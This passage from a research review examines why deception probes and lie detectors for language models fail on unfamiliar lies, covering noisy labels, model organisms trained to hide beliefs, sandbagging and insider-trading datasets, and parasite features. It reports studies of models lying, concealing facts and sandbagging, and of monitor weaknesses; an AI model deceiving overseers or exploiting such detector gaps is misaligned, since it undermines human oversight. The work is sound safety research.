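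They offer three explanations for the failure:

1. The model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, a star next to a multiple-choice option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice on other grounds. If the part of the network that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, no amount of training can teach the model to report it.
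2. Some supposed lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may change it when the user disagrees, without any plan to mislead.
3. The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role, in which case it contradicts its earlier answer without lying.

The first explanation fits their finding that models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. But it applies mainly to lies about the model's own reasoning, and explains little about false statements that the model can check. If either of the other two explanations is correct, some of the labels are wrong. Under all three, a detector can still score well on familiar types of lies by learning their surface form.

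### Noisy labels

About a quarter of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and they say that they find it hard to trust even the best ones. It matters whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. If a random share q of the labels in each class is wrong, even a perfect lie detector has an expected AUROC of only

1 − q.

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.95 on the types it was trained on only if at most about 5% of their labels are wrong at random. Random errors alone would explain the AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types only if 25% to 30% of those labels were wrong. Systematic errors are a more plausible problem. If every change of mind is labeled a lie, a detector can reproduce the labels very well by detecting changes of mind, and then fail on other kinds of lie.

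*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that clear examples of strategic deception are hard to obtain. Cooney and colleagues raise the same concern about model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. In seven existing families of model organisms, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

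They therefore trained 13 new models for which there is more evidence of a hidden belief. Some of these treat the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in a French translation, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. The table compares three detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

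| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detectors did badly even with better labels, so label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Apollo's probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, so much of its lost accuracy came from the threshold. Apollo's probe also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender. The probe on the answer to "did you lie?" still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 there, so fine-tuning is the likelier reason it failed on the trained models.

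A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. More generally, they point out that checking whether a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so verified examples are always lies that some method can detect.

### Several kinds of deception

The detectors may also fail because "deception" includes both lies and misleading answers that are not false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested probes for the truth of a statement on misleading answers of this second kind. For instance, a model asked what industry a company operates in could reply that the company originally manufactured LEDs. The table gives the share of 97 answers of each kind that the probes flagged.

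| Model | Training data | Lies | Misleading but not false | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Falsehood is a core feature of lies, but a truth probe that uses it can still miss deception that involves no false statement. Training and testing probes on questions with answers, instead of isolated statements, helped them detect misleading answers. But some of these answers don't address the question, as when a question about a hippopotamus's diet gets a reply about what predators hunt. The probes may therefore have detected poor answers rather than an intention to mislead.

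Natarajan and colleagues' results also suggest that deception takes different forms. The pair of instructions that gave the best probe depended on the dataset. Instructions about concealment worked best for sandbagging, and instructions about lying under pressure worked best for the denial of known facts. Based on their scores, 16 deception probes fell into a few groups, and probes in the same group tended to flag the same responses. The team's original probe often flagged fiction, which suggests that it responded to invented content regardless of its purpose.

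A stronger claim is that different kinds of deception share no feature that a detector could find. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that a single direction in the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, although probes that combined at least five directions recovered the signal. By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector built on one family of models worked on two others, and that transfer between prompt formats within a family had a mean AUROC of 0.873. It also notes that transfer across families and formats is partly entangled with prompt structure.

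A probe may transfer poorly even when the new data contain the relevant information. On nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, probes trained on that same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993, though these probes can also rely on shortcuts. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) likewise finds that activations on the new data can separate deceptive from honest responses, but that the original probe learns a direction that does not transfer. Whether a single direction would work for every kind of deception is unresolved.

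### What improved the detectors

Instructions targeted at particular kinds of deception helped, if one knows which kind to expect. For each of their ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the probes trained with such instructions. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, and the AUROC on the dataset where the ranking had been reversed from 0.374 to 0.697. But they chose each probe by its score on the same data that they report, which exaggerates the gain. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, a later version of the work, reports a gain of only 0.032 from a single probe for all the datasets. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on their prompted lies, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

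Training on more varied data gave mixed results. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more types of lies in training did not improve results on new types. Most of the gain came in the first 400 examples and did not extend to new types. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, however, training on text in several styles restored mean AUROCs to about 0.98 on unseen styles. Using training data in which format was unrelated to the label also repaired the probes for evaluation awareness.

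These results are compatible if the kind of variety matters more than the amount. Presenting both honest and deceptive answers in many styles makes style useless as a clue. Adding another kind of lie may only add another shortcut, if each kind has its own superficial difference from honest answers. But none of the studies compared varying the style with varying the kind of lie on the same data.

Larger models were often better detectors without any special training. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about a transcript, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the transcripts were easy because they included an explicit instruction to lie. Probes also improved with the model. In Cooney and colleagues' tests of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was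 more capable. They did not test whether this holds for lies that come from training.

Probes detected harmful requests better when the language model was told to classify the request before the probe read its activations. David and Fomin followed the user's text with a short instruction asking for a verdict of "malicious" or "benign". On datasets left out of training, this raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose score was already close to the maximum. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, so the benefit came mostly from the request to classify rather than from any mention of harm.

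### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is a second detector, called an OOD detector, that warns when an input does not belong to any class the classifier was trained on. OOD detectors often use the classifier's own confidence, so they can inherit its reliance on spurious features. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of pictures. They then added pictures without birds and set the detector to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures.

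| Pictures with the usual background in training | Empty landscapes wrongly accepted | Unrelated pictures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

The figures often varied by more than ten points between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The evidence that the background was responsible is more direct, since the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes with no bird as water birds and 80.7% of the land scenes with no bird as land birds.

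A detector that measured how far a picture's internal features lay from those of the training pictures did much better on unrelated pictures. When 70% of the training pictures had the usual background, it wrongly accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, but 69% of the empty landscapes. The detector was therefore least reliable on pictures that shared the spurious feature with the training data, which were also the pictures the classifier was most likely to mistake for birds.

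## Whether a detector reads a feature that the model uses

In research on probes, "causal" has a second meaning. Researchers often call a direction in a model's activations causal if the model uses it, so that changing the activations along that direction changes the model's behaviour. A feature can be causal in this sense without being a cause of the label, and the model may not use a feature that does cause the label.

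If a network recognises cows by the pasture behind them, weakening the pasture feature in its activations makes it less likely to answer "cow". The network uses this feature even though pasture does not cause an animal to be a cow. A detector can also read a cause of the label from a neuron that the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that is +1 when the subject of a sentence is a woman and −1 when it is a man, but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the label is the pronoun that correctly continues "The woman ran down the street because". The subject's gender is a cause of this label, and a probe on the added neuron would predict the label perfectly, but the model does not use the neuron.

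The two meanings are closer for lies than for harmful requests. A direction that makes the model lie is also a cause of the label, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model does. Changing the model's activations cannot alter whether a request is harmful, since that depends on the request.

### From use to generalisation

If a model needs a certain feature to lie, a probe that reads this feature should work wherever the model lies. A probe trained on role-play might instead learn to detect theatrical language, which is missing when the model lies about insider trading. This argument assumes that the model has one such feature, that interventions can identify it, and that the model keeps using it in new settings.

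The best evidence for the argument concerns wrong answers rather than lies. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly in five tasks where earlier research had at least partly worked out how the model computes its answer. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and it computes whether that name came first or second. Huang and colleagues copied this value from a new sentence into sentences that the model had completed correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the model had computed the value correctly for the new sentence, so its answer to that sentence was probably right.

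They then changed details of the inputs that should not matter. The table gives the AUROC for one change in each task.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on last word of prompt | Check of computed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging a price, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, other examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
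| Multiple-choice exams, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, greater length | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The check differs from the probe in both method and features. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of linear probe on the features that the model uses, which makes for a fairer comparison. On ordinary inputs, this probe and the one on the last word had equal AUROCs for prices (0.955) and for facts (0.895). After the changes, the AUROC of the probe on the used features was 0.02 to 0.10 higher. In the exam and instruction tasks, the two probes did about equally well both before and after the changes.

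Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. A lie detector built on the mechanism a model usually uses to lie would miss lies produced by an unusual one. This problem does not arise when predicting correctness, because the answer is often wrong when the model abandons its usual mechanism, and Huang and colleagues' check is meant to detect that change.

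### One feature or several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. So a general direction exists, but training on a single kind does not find it.

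But the model may not use the general direction. Ying and colleagues changed the activations of a smaller Llama model while it processed factual questions, and measured the gap in log-probability between a right and a wrong answer. Changes along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while changes along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the use of factual questions may have favoured the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction, which detects the most kinds of lie, could be a combination of specific directions that the model uses only separately.

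Lies about knowledge seem to involve a separate feature. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it does know. The researchers had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the average activations as a direction for detecting lies. On three of four models, this direction transferred better across a benchmark with several kinds of lie than probes trained on single datasets. But on Llama-3.3-70B, when lies and honest denials both read "I do not know the answer", it did no better than random directions at telling them apart.

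A different direction, based on whether the model knows the answer, separated these identical sentences on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. A lie requires both knowing the answer and denying it, much as "not" affects the meaning of a review only together with the adjective. In a small test, steering a model with the role-play direction (adding it to or subtracting it from the activations) made the model less likely to disclose a hidden fact. A direction can therefore influence concealment even if it fails to detect a lie.

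*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B uses the same feature when it is instructed to deceive and when it deceives spontaneously, with only an incentive to do so. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. Each direction also changed behaviour in the other setting. Without steering, responses to the incentive prompts scored 6 out of 100 for fabrication. Adding the instructed direction raised the score to 85, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46.

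Detection showed the opposite pattern. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous deception. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe trained on spontaneous deception could barely detect it (0.53). Luikham's results support a shared feature, but they suggest that steering and detection work best at different positions.

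### Accurate probes with no effect on the model

The way regression assigns weights can make a probe miss what the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as the year of a person's birth. Ordinary regression picks the weights with the smallest squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights. If the activations are described by directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each direction is

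w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. If activations barely vary along a direction, the denominator is tiny without a penalty, and even a chance covariance can produce a huge weight.

Suppose there are 100 examples, the target has variance 1, and the activations have two directions, of which the model uses only A.

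| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| B, unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

B's correlation with the target is only 0.1, which often happens by chance with 100 examples, yet the ordinary probe gives B 25 times the weight of A. The squared error on these examples is 0.35 for the ordinary probe and 0.36 for the ridge probe, so it hardly distinguishes them. We can distinguish them by taking two inputs that differ by 4 along A and replacing one input's value along the probe's direction with the other's. This changes A by almost 4 with the ridge probe but by less than 0.01 with the ordinary probe, so intervening with the ordinary probe leaves the model's output practically the same.

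Emneby and colleagues made such swaps between people's names in Llama-2-7B and compared the decade the model then predicted with the second person's real decade of birth. The squared error was 13.7 for the ordinary probe, the same as with no swap. It fell to 7.1 for the best ridge probe and 6.4 for distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches directly for the direction whose swaps work best. They chose the ridge penalty by its effect in these swaps, and too large a penalty made the effect weaker again.

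The probes were not tested on data from another source. On new names of the same kind, the ordinary probe's error was 0.38, compared with 0.05 on its training data, so a normal held-out test would have exposed the problem. But a direction that the network does not use can still be a reliable predictor. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the network did not use the ordinary probe's direction, yet that probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data.

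For a binary label, an extremely large ridge penalty gives the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared this difference of means with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, and the difference of means was better at steering them. The reverse was true for sycophancy. Their logistic probes had the same penalty on large weights as Apollo's. Lie detectors that transfer poorly may therefore already be regularised, so regularisation alone is unlikely to fix them.

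*Rift* found a direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that separated lies from honest answers, but adding this direction did not make the model lie. Subtracting it from lying responses did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answers by a sensitivity measure. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Even the shared features did not control honesty. The prompt told the model to answer falsely, and removing these features mostly changed its answers from "true"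 to "false" without making them more accurate.

### Parasite features

An intervention can also change behaviour without revealing a feature that the model uses. For example, the model with the extra gender neuron, whose value is g, might also have a direction n that controls the next verb. The verb is plural when n is above 0, and n is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", so both normally get singular verbs. Suppose a researcher takes the direction halfway between g and n, and replaces the value along it for "the man" with the value for "the woman". This raises both g and n by 1, so n becomes 0.5 and the model continues "the man" with a plural verb. The result wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs after feminine subjects.

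Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. One direction distinguishes the inputs without affecting the output, another steers the output, and the intervention connects them. Using DAS, they found a parasite feature linking gender to plural verbs in Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in two-digit addition. It had been proposed as a real feature in an established benchmark. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need those dimensions, but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

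These searches had slightly more freedom than a search for a single direction, which worked less well in both tasks. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can arise even with a single direction, under stricter conditions. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had earlier described interventions that mislead by using a part of the activations that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can overlap with such a part. Sutter and colleagues' objection is different because their two directions can each be active in normal use and still be unrelated.

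A search for a lie feature could go wrong in the same way, by connecting a direction that detects role-play to one that makes the model lie. The result would pass an intervention test on role-play, but a detector built on it might respond only to role-play.

### Accurate probes and linear representations

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) questions whether an accurate probe even shows that a feature is one of the main directions along which a model's activations vary. A network with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 random features.

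They therefore also predicted the activations from the true factors. In DINOv3, an image model, a probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations.

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and the scale of the predictions was so far off that the probes needed recalibrating on the new style. Lie detectors have a similar problem with misplaced thresholds.

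This drop doesn't show that less linear representations transfer worse. In the simulation, probes on two trained networks did equally well out of distribution, although the true factors explained 99% of the variation in one network's activations and 78% in the other's.

### Choosing a few components

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* looks for better directions but does not examine whether the model uses them. The researchers trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on a role-play dataset and tested them on three other datasets. They described the activations by their first 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They then searched for a small subset of these components on which a probe would transfer.

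At each step, the search added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights came only from role-play, and the final score came from other examples in the test dataset. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough. The table shows the two datasets on which the ordinary probe had the most room to improve.

| Probe | Reporting insider trading | Sandbagging |
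|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components with test-set labels shows what is possible, but a developer would have no labels for an unfamiliar kind of lie. The 19 components in the second row are a fairer test. GPT-5-mini chose them by reading the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judging whether the contrast would help to detect deception elsewhere. Using these components closed 78% of the gap to the best subset on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

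On these two datasets, it did not work to choose the components with the most variance or those that the original probe weighted most heavily. One component that the label-based search chose for both datasets contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. This feature transferred, but it is not what makes an answer a lie, because honest people also deny things. The researchers did not intervene on the components, so it is unknown whether the model uses them.

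### Which results bear on new data

The studies of ordinary regression, parasite features and the truth probe in Gemma show when a direction fails to explain a model's behaviour, but none of them tested a detector on another source of data. The work on drawing styles and on principal components tested transfer but didn't use interventions, so it cannot show whether features that the model uses transfer better than others.

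In tasks whose mechanism was already partly known, Huang and colleagues found that detectors worked better when they read features the model uses. For deception, Luikham, and separately Bajwa and Poesio, found that the directions that changed behaviour most were not the best detectors. A direct test would be to train many lie probes with the same held-out accuracy, measure how strongly each probe's direction affects whether the model lies, and check whether the size of that effect predicts the probe's AUROC on other kinds of lie.
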